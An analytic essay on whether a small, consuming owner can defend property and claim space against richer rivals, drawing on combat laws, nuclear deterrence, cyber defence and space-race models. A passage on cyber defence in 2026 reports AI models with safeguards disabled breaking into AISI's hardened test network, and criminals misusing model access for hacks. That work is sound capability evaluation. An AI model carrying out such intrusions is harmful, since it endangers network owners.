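The number of weapons the attackers get back depends on how the two sides fight. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed two laws of combat. His linear law describes fights in which each soldier can take on only one opponent at a time, as with swords in a narrow pass. A side's strength is then its numbers multiplied by the quality of each fighter. If each of the owner's machines is 100 times as good as each of the attackers', the attackers need 100 times as many, so *k* is 100.

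The square law describes fights in which everyone can shoot at everyone else. Doubling an army doubles its fire, and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many targets. Let *A* be the number of attackers, *D* the number of defenders and *q* the quality of each defender. Each side loses fighters in proportion to the fire it receives:

attackers lost per minute = *q* × *D*, and defenders lost per minute = *A*

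It follows that *A*² − *q* × *D*² stays constant during the fight. The attackers win if this number is positive, so they need only √*q* times as many machines as the defenders. If each defending machine is worth 100 attacking ones, *k* is 10 instead of 100, and the consuming owner is safe for less than two years instead of 37. To get a *k* of 100, each defending machine would have to be worth 10,000 attacking ones.

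Under the square law, attackers also lose fewer machines the more they send. Suppose the owner has one machine of quality 100. Under the linear law, attackers lose 100 machines in destroying it, however many they send. Under the square law, they lose about six if they send 11, half a machine on average if they send 100, and a twentieth of one if they send 1,000. The owner who deterred profit-seekers with 1% of their fortune could therefore still be in danger as rivals grew richer, because rivals who could send more machines would lose almost none of them.

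Real battles don't follow either law closely. Still, a small owner should prefer defences that limit how many attackers can fight at once, such as tunnels or a single guarded entrance.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that a fixed *k* implies that if $3 million of attack is just enough to beat $1 million of defence, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. This need not be true. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it, so doubling its length can much more than double its value. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and German forces went round it in 1940.

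In one model of an invasion, an attacker can strike at several points along a front. The defender doesn't know which point the attacker will choose, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates its forces, but only so many troops can usefully fit at one point. Suppose there are ten points, each side can use at most one unit of troops at each, and only the attacking troops in excess of twice the defender's strength at a point get through. If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit against a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. If each has three, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points, against 0.3 units at each, and a total of 1.2 get through. If each has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, the attacker can't bring more than one, and no troops get through.

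So growth helps the attacker first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever defenders can eventually cover every route and have the advantage on any route they cover fully.

Five units of defence are enough to stop an attacker of any size here, because extra attackers have no room to fight. The consuming owner has ten units in year 0 and more every year after that, so they stay safe even as their share falls to zero.

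However, this protection depends on the front staying the same. Rivals with far more money could invent weapons that concentrate more force in one place, or find an eleventh point to attack. The model also covers only one round of fighting. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds wouldn't usually change the pattern, but they haven't examined this in depth, and they were mainly thinking of two sides that grow together. A rival with 241 times as much as the owner could attack repeatedly until the defenders at one of the points were worn out.

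Their other main model concerns software flaws that attackers find before defenders do. Both sides search at random, and a flaw is dangerous only if the attacker has found it and the defender hasn't:

dangerous flaws = flaws the attacker finds × fraction the defender misses

Suppose a consuming owner's software has ten flaws and finding each one costs 0.05 units. The owner spends 1% of their wealth on searching, and the other owners together spend 0.05% of theirs. In year 0 the owner finds two flaws and the others find 0.9 on average, so there are about 0.7 dangerous flaws, meaning ones the others find and the owner misses. By year 25 the number rises to 5.7, because the others find nearly all the flaws and the owner finds only about four. By year 50 it falls to 1.2. From year 55 it is zero however much the others spend, because the owner finds every flaw.

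This works only if the number of flaws stays fixed. If programmers add new ones as fast as the economy grows, the owner never catches up. But the owner doesn't have to do all the searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants to fix a program as one defender, so an owner who uses the same software as a large bank benefits from the bank's repairs. Defenders also benefit if automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws.

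Some defences may never provide full coverage. Suppose a ship fires two missiles at each incoming one, and each defending missile has an independent 80% chance of hitting. On average, 4% of the incoming missiles get through. That is 0.4 out of ten, but 40 out of a thousand, even though the defender also fires a hundred times as many missiles in the larger attack. The defender can't close the gap by filling the sky with missiles, because they would interfere with each other.

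Garfinkel and Dafoe think large drone swarms would probably help attackers at first and might later help defenders, if enough drones could fill the air around a target. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, are more hopeful that drones could help Taiwan against China, a much larger rival. They argue that drones could increase an invader's losses and disrupt its supplies, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply and keep producing them. That condition is demanding for Taiwan because it has fewer factories than China.

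### Is a nuclear arsenal enough?

Nuclear weapons are the best candidate for a defence that works regardless of the owner's share. They threaten to punish an attack rather than stop it. A second-strike force is one that can still retaliate after an enemy has tried to destroy it, usually because some of its weapons are on submarines that the enemy can't find.

France built its doctrine on this idea in the 1960s, calling it the deterrence of the strong by the weak. The Soviet Union was far larger and could have destroyed France, but General Pierre Gallois, one of the doctrine's main advocates, argued that France needed only to threaten more damage than conquering it was worth. In 2025 France had about 290 warheads, while Russia had more than 4,000 in its military stockpile. France keeps at least one missile submarine at sea at all times.

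The argument that the ability to retaliate is sufficient protection doesn't depend on the rival's budget, because a rival's willingness to lose its largest cities doesn't grow in proportion to its wealth. Kenneth Waltz accordingly held that a country that can retaliate after any attack gains little by matching its enemy's arsenal.

Wealth still matters if it lets a rival destroy the arsenal before it can be used. Suppose a small power has 100 hidden warheads, and a rival has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the rival has only a 0.6% chance of destroying them all. If its chance against each warhead rises to 99.9%, its chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%. In reality the losses wouldn't be independent, since sinking one submarine destroys all its missiles.

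The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that better sensors and more accurate missiles are already making nuclear forces harder to hide. A much richer country could also build missile defences to stop the few warheads that survived a first strike. Tom Davidson suggests that a large technological lead might overcome nuclear deterrence, and it would probably have to do so in one of these ways. If it did, the threshold would depend after all on the ratio between what a rival must spend to find or block one more warhead and what it costs to hide or build one.

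Others think superiority matters even when both sides can retaliate. Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He reasons that a side expecting to suffer less in a nuclear war can take a bigger risk of starting one. But Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than two hundred threats meant to make another state change course, and found that nuclear powers succeeded no more often than other states. Both camps discuss the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union and the Soviets withdrew their missiles. But the United States also promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to take its own missiles out of Turkey, and six of President Kennedy's advisers later wrote that nuclear superiority hadn't been critical.

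There have been too few nuclear crises to settle this, and stronger states usually have advantages besides warheads. But the two camps disagree mainly about bargaining. A small arsenal could protect a country's survival but be little use in smaller disputes. Britain's nuclear weapons didn't stop Argentina, which had none, from invading the Falklands. Similarly, an owner with a second-strike force might be safe from conquest but still lose disputes about trade or taxes.

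### Cyber defence in 2026

No private owner has a nuclear arsenal, but many have computer networks to defend. Network security will matter even more if AI systems manage nearly all wealth, because someone who takes over an owner's AI system could take everything the owner has without using physical force.

On 24 November 2026, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the attackers combined hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were fast and persistent, but all of them used weaknesses that defenders already knew about. The officials thought good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks they had seen.

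Computer security sounds like a threshold good, meaning that an owner needs enough of it, however much others have. An owner who keeps software up to date and limits who can use what gets most of the protection, and doesn't lose it when a neighbour spends more. But most of the attacks officials have seen were on easy targets. A criminal who finds one network well protected can try the next, so some of the benefit may come from being better protected than other people. An owner wouldn't get that benefit against a rich rival that wanted their property in particular, because the rival wouldn't switch to an easier target.

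A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is closer to that case. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest test network in every completed run. They had no human help, and the designers hadn't planted a way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the newer of the two successful models typically took about 15 hours and $168. Protecting the network surely cost much more than that, which would put *k* far below one.

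In practice *k* is probably higher than this suggests, because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a head start. The cost also leaves out what OpenAI spent on developing the models. Still, the test shows that defences that defeat one generation of AI can fail against the next. If there is a threshold, it rises as attackers' models improve, so an owner who has met it once has to keep spending on defence. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) similarly warned that progress in frontier AI changes the risks for every organisation.

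David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI currently helps attackers more than defenders, and Martin (2026) explains his practical reason in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacking AI can tell whether it has succeeded, and a failed attempt does little harm, so it can try again. Defenders have no clear sign of success. They also work on systems that people are using, where a bad repair can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. Giving the defender ten times as much computing power wouldn't remove that bottleneck. The NCSC is building automatic defences for government networks and plans to publish a research agenda on these problems, so the imbalance may not last.

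Attack and defence both show signs of the rapid growth that Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that AI is helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had more than a thousand repairs in one month, and that he expects many more attacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) expects the number of newly disclosed flaws to keep rising for a long time before levelling off. This fits the phase in which growth favours attackers, but doesn't establish that a phase favouring defenders will follow. For that, defenders would have to find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones, and AI now writes a great deal of new software.

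An owner's position also depends on which models each side can use. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. That is about twice the lag that Raschka measured for general ability. If criminals have only open models, an owner who pays for a closed one has about half a year to find and repair flaws before the criminals' models can find them. If the owner relies on an open model and a rival uses the best closed one, the rival has the same head start. A small owner can afford access to a good model today, so the danger would come mainly from rivals who kept their best models private.

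### Depending on a state

Private owners mostly rely on states and alliances for protection, so the formula should use the combined share of everyone who will fight on the owner's side. In year 50, with a *k* of 100, the consuming owner has 0.41% of all wealth and needs 0.99% to be safe. A single reinvesting owner has about 1.1%, so one reliable ally is enough, and will always be enough because the ally's share doesn't fall. With a *k* of 3, the consuming owner needs 23 of the ninety reinvesting owners as allies.

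A state can also protect people regardless of their wealth. France's submarines deter an attack on a village as much as an attack on a rich suburb of Paris. A citizen's share of wealth can fall a long way without weakening this protection, provided the government stays willing to provide it and the country remains strong enough. If taxes are proportional to wealth, owners who consume even get the protection cheaply, because owners who reinvest pay for nearly all of it.

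But the owner has no such defence against the state. British landowners were safe from foreign armies for most of the twentieth century and still lost much of their property to taxes that other people had voted for. A government today relies on soldiers and police officers, who sometimes refuse its orders. If AI systems did this work and obeyed whoever commanded them, an owner's safety would depend much more on who commanded them. Owners who reinvest might gain control of those systems through elections, through lobbying or by supplying the machines, and the consuming owner's defences against outsiders would then be useless.

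## Does consuming now forfeit a permanent share of space?

Armies, laws and secure software protect property that already has an owner, but the stars and nearly all of the Sun's energy are still unowned. How much of them an owner gets may depend on how rich that owner is when people start taking them. If the first division lasts, an owner with a small share of wealth at that point could have a small share of space forever.

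If an owner spends now and goes into space later, some galaxies will move permanently out of reach in the meantime because the universe is expanding. Rivals may also take the galaxies still within reach.

### Waiting when nobody else is racing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the stars give off energy that nobody uses, and that delay in settling space means an enormous number of possible lives are never lived. He still thought that someone who wants to maximise total welfare should care much more about safety than speed. By his estimate, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

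Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that something leaving now at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. This number falls by about one part in five billion each year. Waiting a million years would lose 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting 100 million years would lose 2%. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it makes ships even one part in five billion faster. These figures assume that the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts.

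By this measure, an owner who spends on houses and holidays for fifty years forfeits a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe. Over that time, the owner's share of wealth falls by 96%. If people divided the galaxies in proportion to wealth, the owner would get about 2 billion of them if the division took place in year 0, but about 83 million if it took place in year 50.

Ord's figures are a good reason for civilisation as a whole to take its time, but delay is bad for an owner who consumes, because their share halves about every ten and a half years until space is divided.

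### Racing for the same targets

Dividing space by wealth would be generous compared with what could happen in a race. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, imagines groups that can turn matter into energy with perfect efficiency. A group makes a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest as fuel. If all the energy in the fuel goes into moving the probes, then

speed = *c* × √(1 − *f*²)

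where *c* is the speed of light. A group that makes half its resources into probes can send them at 87% of *c*. If it makes only a tenth into probes, it can send them at 99.5%.

Suppose two groups start from the same place at the same time, and whoever reaches a target first keeps it. The richer group can send the same probes to the same targets with more fuel and reach all of them first.

In the running example, suppose each unit of wealth is matter that its owner can convert this way, and a fleet with a probe for every target weighs 5 units. In year 0 the consuming owner has 10 units and can send the fleet at 87% of *c*. The others act together, have 90 units and reach 99.8%. At a target a billion light years away, the owner's probe arrives about 153 million years after theirs, if we ignore the expansion of the universe. By year 50 the owner can reach 99.3% of *c*, and the probe arrives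 only 6.6 million years late. Growing richer has narrowed the gap, but the others still reach every star first, so the owner would spend wealth on the fleet and get nothing, like a losing bidder in an all-pay auction.

Sandberg describes several options for the weaker group, one of which is to send fewer, faster probes. If the consuming owner aims at only a tenth of the targets in year 0, their probes slightly outrun the others'. In general, the owner can win a fraction of the targets up to the ratio of the two fortunes, which is 11% in year 0 and 0.41% in year 50. Concentrating therefore wins the owner a share of the targets roughly equal to their share of wealth, but only if the others spread their fuel evenly. If the others learn which targets the owner has chosen, they can move fuel to those and win them too, though they may have to leave some of their other targets for later.

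All probes may also have the same top speed, because close to the speed of light a grain of dust can destroy a probe and interstellar gas hits it like a beam of radiation. If the limit is 99% of *c*, the 5-unit fleet needs about 35 units of resources, and having more doesn't make it faster. If the ships aren't ready until year 50, the consuming owner has enough to match anyone's speed.

An owner's share of wealth can still matter for claiming space, even though this looks like a threshold good, because the richer group can send several probes to each target in case some fail on the way. Sandberg compares the extra probes to lottery tickets. If both sides spend everything on probes in year 50, the owner has 0.41% of them.

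The weaker group could also leave early, preferably in secret. Whether this works depends on how much faster later ships will be. With distance in light years and speeds as fractions of *c*, a ship that waits will arrive sooner if

distance × (1/slower speed − 1/faster speed) > years of delay

Waiting a year to launch a ship gets it to a destination a billion light years away sooner if the delay makes the ship faster by about a billionth of *c*. For a destination a thousand light years away, the gain has to be about a thousandth of *c*. A small owner's head start therefore helps much more in the race for nearby stars than in the race for distant galaxies, where a better ship will almost certainly overtake theirs. Sandberg expects rational groups to wait until their technology stops improving, at which point the richer group wins, so the weaker group has a strong reason not to wait.

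Fleeing might be another option. *Outrunning the law* (Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2015) concludes that competing groups will most likely either expand in all directions to claim as much as possible, or leave at a large fraction of the speed of light to escape pursuers. A group with enough head start can settle so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents the others from ever following. This would presumably not appeal to an owner who wants a comfortable estate near home.

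### Near first, then far

A poorer group can also get there first by saving. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and spends them on a direct flight to a destination 200 light years away. The trip takes 240 years at 83% of *c*. Its rival can reach only 55% of *c*, so a direct flight would take it about 360 years. But if the rival first takes over nearby resources and uses them for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years in total. To arrive first, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

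Sandberg calls this a major strategic mistake by the first group, which could have taken the nearby resources itself. The rival must also put what it captures to use quickly. Sandberg cites an earlier estimate that doing so takes about 40 years, which would use up all the time available in a race over 200 light years, but not in one over millions of light years.

The strategy is a form of reinvestment, so it can help a poor owner who is willing to save, but not one who keeps spending.

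Still, an owner who wants to consume at the destination need not be slow, because instructions to build pleasant houses on arrival add almost nothing to a probe's weight. Such an owner could compete as hard as anybody until the last target has been claimed, and consume afterwards. An owner who spends on consumption before the launch loses the race.

### How much does a launch cost?

An older model suggests there might be little left to consume afterwards. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers colonists who land at a star, grow, and send out more ships. He assumes that nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each goes to whoever arrives first. If colonists differ in their values, the frontier will eventually contain only those who did whatever it took to stay there, because colonists who stop to build something lasting fall behind.

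Growth at the frontier is very fast, but so many ships are lost on the way that each colony produces, on average, only one new colony. Hanson compares this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists use up the prize by competing for it. A consuming owner's descendants would lose the frontier, but the winners would already have used much of what they took as fuel.

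This selection needs many generations of colonies. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that two or three generations would be enough to settle every reachable galaxy. Their probes fly directly from one solar system to each galaxy, build copies of themselves there, and spread to its stars. Each probe carries a 30-gram self-copying machine and a rocket for slowing down. The table gives the energy needed to launch all the probes, expressed as the time panels around the whole Sun would take to collect it. The last column gives the time it would take the consuming owner in year 50, if they had 0.41% of those panels.

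| Rocket for slowing down | Launch speed | Galaxies reached | Using all the panels | Using the owner's 0.41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 50% of *c* | 116 million | 30 minutes | 5 days |
| Nuclear fusion | 80% of *c* | 762 million | 6 hours | 2 months |
| Antimatter | 99% of *c* | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 23 days |

Armstrong and Sandberg remark that a civilisation could spend nearly all its energy on its own amusement and still have enough for these launches many times over. The same would be true of the owner who consumes. If they put 1% of their energy towards the fusion fleet, they could launch it after about 17 years.

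The estimate depends very heavily on the mass of the self-copying machine. Nobody has built one that weighs 30 grams and can start a civilisation from an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg's upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a 1980 design. At that mass, the fusion fleet would need all the panels for 11,400 years, and the consuming owner would need about 2.8 million years to launch it. By Ord's figures, even a wait that long would put only about 0.06% of the reachable galaxies out of reach, so a small owner with no rivals could use the heavier machines and still reach nearly all of them.

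Sandberg's later work supports the view that expansion needn't waste much. Groups that first harvest a small region can travel at almost any feasible speed and reach a vastly larger one. He makes an exception for rivals already at the speed limit, who could use up any amount of resources on extra chances to win. The wasteful race Hanson describes is therefore most likely where rivals are evenly matched and have no agreement.

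### The race for the Sun's energy

Launching such a fleet would first require a great deal of solar energy, and less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg describe how people could collect nearly all of the Sun's output. They would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet for material to make more collectors, which would power more mining. Even if each batch took five years to build and put into orbit, the machines would take Mercury apart in 31 years, with most of the mining happening in the last four.

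Growth like this makes it hard for latecomers to catch up. If the leader's collectors multiply about 80-fold in the first four years, a rival that starts then has to invest about 80 times as much as the leader did to match it. A leader that began with $500 million would force the rival to spend about $40 billion, and the rival may not be able to build and launch that much equipment in time. The leader could also put collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's.

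There are good reasons to doubt that a small head start would be so decisive. If machines can copy themselves in space, they can probably do so on Earth too. A rival that spent those four years growing just as fast on Earth would have 80 times as much to invest. Getting a long lead in secret would also be hard, because developing the necessary mining, manufacturing and power transmission technology would take a huge research programme. Growth might stall for lack of some rare material needed for computers or engines. But advanced robots may need far less than Armstrong and Sandberg's five-year building time, and then even a few months' lead could matter.

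The first doubt doesn't help a consuming owner much, because they have been growing more slowly than the others. How badly they do depends on their rule for spending. Growing eighty-fold in four years means roughly tripling every year, so collectors that start with a billionth of the Sun's energy would capture all of it in about nineteen years. Suppose the consuming owner starts with 10% of the collectors and everyone else reinvests.

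| What the owner spends during the nineteen years | Owner's final share of the Sun's energy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| 7% of wealth each year | 6.6% |
| 70% of returns each year | Less than a millionth |

Spending 7% of wealth is the same as spending 70% of returns at the running example's 10% return, but not in a race where wealth triples every year. In such a race, an owner who spends 7% of wealth each year loses about a third of their share, while one who spends 70% of returns loses nearly all of it.

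The competition for sunlight also ends once collectors surround the Sun, because nobody can then capture more by reinvesting. After that, an owner who maintains their collectors can spend the rest of their income every year without losing share, provided others respect the claim. An owner therefore gives up far more by consuming before the sunlight is divided than by consuming afterward. One who waits nineteen years to consume could have 10% of the Sun's energy to spend for as long as the Sun shines.

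### Could 60% of wealth take 90% of the prize?

Davidson also discusses seizing new resources in the Forethought essay that contains his argument about trading blocs. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the solar system, or its lead might let it take more than 90%. Other countries might resist because they could foresee being dominated. The leader might reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, or it might get there first. Davidson leaves the question open.

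We can restate this with the ratio form of a contest. If the exponent *r* is about 5.4, the contest is very decisive, and a side with 60% of the resources wins 90% of the prize. In year 0, the consuming owner would win only 0.0007% of the prize against a united bloc with 90 units, but more than 99.9% against ninety separate owners with one unit each, because the consuming owner would be by far the richest competitor. By year 50, each of the ninety has about 117 units, and the consuming owner's portion falls to 0.005%. In a winner-takes-all race, an owner could therefore win nearly everything by competing while still ahead, but almost nothing by waiting until the others are richer.

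Davidson also explains how dividing space in proportion to wealth can still do lasting harm. Suppose one country has 90% of world output because its technology is temporarily better. Normally the others would catch up once the leader ran out of things to invent. But if the leader claims 90% of the solar system before then, the others will still have only 10% of the resources even after copying all its technology.

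A permanent division of space removes the consuming owner's chance to recover if the reinvesting owners' heirs turn to spending, as some British industrialists' heirs may have done. Those heirs could squander their income from space for centuries without the consuming owner gaining any more space.

### What the owner would have to set aside

An owner can avoid this without giving up consumption. Suppose that in year 0 they put one of their ten units into a fund that reinvests everything at 10%, and keep spending from the other nine at the same rate as before. Their spending falls by a tenth, from 0.7 units a year to 0.63. By year 50 the fund has grown to about 117 units, and the owner's total share of wealth is 1.5% instead of 0.41%. If they put half their fortune into the fund, their share is about 5.4%.

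An even smaller fund is enough if the danger is losing a race to the richest single rival. In the version with ninety separate reinvesting owners, the consuming owner needs to set aside 0.65 units in year 0, a 6.5% cut in spending, to have as much as each of the others in year 50. If all ninety acted together, no fund would be large enough to win the race against them.

The owner has to start the fund early. An owner who waits until year 40 and then sets aside a tenth of their wealth has a share of 0.45% in year 50, hardly better than with no fund. The owner also has to avoid spending the fund later. Someone who enjoys spending might be tempted by a fund worth nearly three times the rest of their fortune, but they could instruct an AI system in advance to refuse withdrawals.

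### Dividing space in advance

Owners could avoid a race by agreeing on shares before anyone leaves. The main existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It lets every country explore and use space, with due regard for the interests of others, but forbids countries to claim sovereignty over any part of it, including the Sun. The treaty doesn't assign shares or set a numerical limit on how much sunlight a country may collect.

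Lawyers disagree about whether the ban on appropriation covers material mined in space. Since 2015, American law has let companies own and sell what they mine there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 calls for countries to share the benefits of the Moon's resources equitably, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it. Practice may settle what the treaties leave open. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, suggests that whoever first reaches places such as the Moon's south pole, which probably has ice, could gain influence over later access.

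The research organisation RAND discusses two systems proposed as models for governing space, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the International Telecommunication Union. Under the convention, a company that wants to mine metal nodules on the international seabed generally has to identify two sites of equal estimated value, one of which the seabed authority reserves for itself or for developing countries. The union coordinates satellites' radio frequencies and orbits. Countries mostly get these in the order they apply, but in some frequency bands the union has reserved at least one orbital position for every member, however poor.

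Reserved portions would help a consuming owner. Suppose the ninety-one people in the example shared half of space equally and divided the other half by wealth in year 50. The consuming owner would get 0.55% of space from the first half and 0.21% from the second, for a total of 0.76%, nearly twice their share of wealth. In year 0, the same rule would have given them about 5.5% instead of the 10% they could have had, so they might well have opposed it then.

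The richer owners might accept such rules because racing uses up a lot of resources. Hanson (2008) argues that how people's descendants treat space will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Sandberg adds that resources may be worth up to 10³⁰ times more if their owners wait until the far future to use them, so a race that made everyone burn them early could waste nearly all their value.

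How much of this saving goes to a small owner depends on how much loss they could cause the others. Suppose that if the others raced against the consuming owner, they would lose 2% of space to extra fuel and the owner would get nothing. Under Nash's formula, the owner gets half the saving, or 1% of space, which is more than their 0.41% share of wealth. But if the others would have to race one another anyway, excluding the owner might take almost no extra fuel, and the owner could expect very little.

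Timing matters for enforcement as well. Sandberg told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that all humans are still on or just above one planet but will eventually be too dispersed to coordinate, so they might want to settle some rules for all their descendants before then. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that falling launch costs could make the present an unusually influential time to work on such rules, though it mostly concerns nearer-term problems such as weapons and debris.

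At great enough distances, it becomes impossible to check whether people are keeping an agreement. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) treats the 16.6 billion light years that light can still cover as a limit on the combined distance of a ship's outward journey at nearly the speed of light and a message home. The two distances are equal, so only colonies within half the maximum distance can ever report back. Those colonies occupy about an eighth of the reachable volume, and nobody at home will ever learn what happened in the rest.

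The owners might avoid this by building the division into the probes, perhaps by sending machines with jointly agreed instructions to each galaxy. They would have to do so before launch, and a promise made long before might not last until then. For example, a country can leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice. If the owners agreed in year 0 that the consuming owner would get 10% of space, the others would have a strong incentive to demand new terms in year 50, when that owner would have 0.41% of the world's wealth to use in enforcing the original agreement.

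## Can whoever settles space first keep it?

If settlers could defend their galaxies with few resources, an early lead would be worth more and a small owner would depend much less on other people's promises. Suppose the consuming owner claims 2 billion galaxies, 10% of those within reach, while they still have 10% of all wealth. If defence takes far fewer resources than attack, they can keep those galaxies and spend the income, however rich other people become. If attack takes fewer resources, owners who keep investing in weapons can take galaxies from owners who don't, so nobody can safely stop competing.

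### A war between two galaxies

In November 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge analysed a hypothetical war between the Milky Way and Andromeda, a neighbouring galaxy about 2.5 million light years away. Rob Wiblin (2026), of 80,000 Hours, presents the analysis and accepts its main conclusion, that a prepared defender has a large advantage. Millidge assumes that the two civilisations are equally strong, each can use the energy of every star in its galaxy, and neither has anything useful left to invent. He also assumes that the defender expects an attack and has spread out its people and industry, and that nothing travels faster than light.

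The attacker's most powerful weapon is a laser. Collectors around many stars could send their combined output, perhaps 10³⁵ watts, at a single target. There is so little gas between galaxies that nearly all the energy would arrive. Blowing the Earth apart takes roughly 10³² joules, which the beam would deliver in about a thousandth of a second. The defender gets no warning, because no light that could reveal the beam arrives before the beam does.

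But by the time the beam arrives, the attacker's information about the target is 5 million years old. Light from the target took 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and the laser took as long to come back. Astronomers could predict a star's position that far ahead, but not the position of a habitat that fires its engines at random. If we ignore gravity, changing a habitat's speed by one metre a second moves it more than 1,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun over 5 million years. The defender should therefore live in billions of moving habitats, each with its own hydrogen for fusion. Wiblin grants that this is somewhat less efficient than building around stars.

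Attackers could also launch solid projectiles that look for targets and steer as they approach. At 90% of the speed of light, each kilogram carries about as much energy as a 28-megaton bomb, and the attacker has to supply all of it. Projectiles also travel more slowly than the light from their launch, so the defender may see them coming. With distance in light years and speed as a fraction of the speed of light,

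years of warning = distance × (1/speed − 1)

A defender would have about 278,000 years' warning of a projectile launched from Andromeda at 90% of the speed of light. Millidge's rougher estimate is up to 250,000 years. A defender who missed the launch and first noticed the projectile inside the Milky Way would still have decades or centuries to respond. The defender could use lasers to blind its sensors and vaporise part of its surface, which would push it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile that can no longer steer will almost certainly miss everything, so the defender doesn't have to destroy it.

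An attacker who wants to take over the galaxy has to send ships that can stop there, which requires far more energy. By Sandberg's rocket formula, a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light must start out weighing 3.7 times as much as its cargo if it brakes with a perfect rocket that turns matter entirely into energy, and about 64,000 times as much if it brakes with a fusion rocket. The exhaust points towards the defender for thousands of years while the ship slows down, so the defender has plenty of time to shoot at the ship. Any crew that survives faces an established civilisation, and the crew's own supplies are millions of years away. Sandberg mentions that a magnetic sail could brake a ship without fuel, which would save most of the weight but wouldn't solve the other problems.

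### Problems with the physics

An unsigned review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, thinks Millidge's conclusion is probably right but disputes several of his steps. One problem is that laser beams spread out. The standard formula is

width of the mirror = 1.22 × wavelength × distance / radius of the spot

To focus infrared light from Andromeda onto a spot 300 km in radius, the attacker would need a mirror, or a linked set of mirrors, about 100 million km wide, which is two-thirds of the distance from the Earth to the Sun. According to the review, Millidge assumed mirrors of around 1,000 km, which would be far too small, but the review's own estimate of 100 to 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance looks far too large. Either correction makes the laser harder to build, which helps the defender.

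The review also objects that deflecting projectiles is not easy, and estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. But launching it at 90% of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so even by the review's estimate, the attacker uses a million times as much energy as the defender.

The assumption that both sides are equally strong is a more serious weakness. An attacker with far more resources could send more projectiles than the defender's lasers could track. But if defence really had a million-to-one advantage, a small owner could withstand a much stronger attacker. With 0.41% of the galaxies, the consuming owner would be safe from everyone else combined if attacking took 241 times as many resources as defending. The owner's share would also stop falling once people had claimed everything, as with the Sun's energy.

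### Destroying the prize

Sandberg's models of space races assume that nobody can take resources once someone has claimed them. His reason is that anyone who can turn matter into energy can also waste it, so a holder who couldn't win a battle could still burn everything before an invader gets it. If a rival spends 5 units to conquer the consuming owner's 43.8 units, and the owner destroys them all first, the rival gains nothing and is 5 units poorer. This protection would be a threshold good, since the owner only needs to be able to destroy their own property in time.

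But the threat has to be believable. A rival could demand half of the property and promise to leave the rest. An owner who wants houses and holidays would rather keep 21.9 units than none, so they would be tempted to give in. They could order an AI system to burn everything in response to any attack, but a false alarm would then destroy all their property.

The threat also fails against an attacker who doesn't want the resources, as Sandberg acknowledges. Such an attacker may want only to get rid of the holder. A rival who cares about its share of wealth might even welcome the destruction. In year 50 the reinvesting owners have 99.59% of all wealth, and if the consuming owner destroyed everything it owned, they would have 100% of what was left.

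### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (July 2025), is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident that defence wins in space. He worries about what would happen if attack won instead, especially if some rivals wanted only to expand. He doesn't argue that attack would win, and he says he isn't an expert on the physics.

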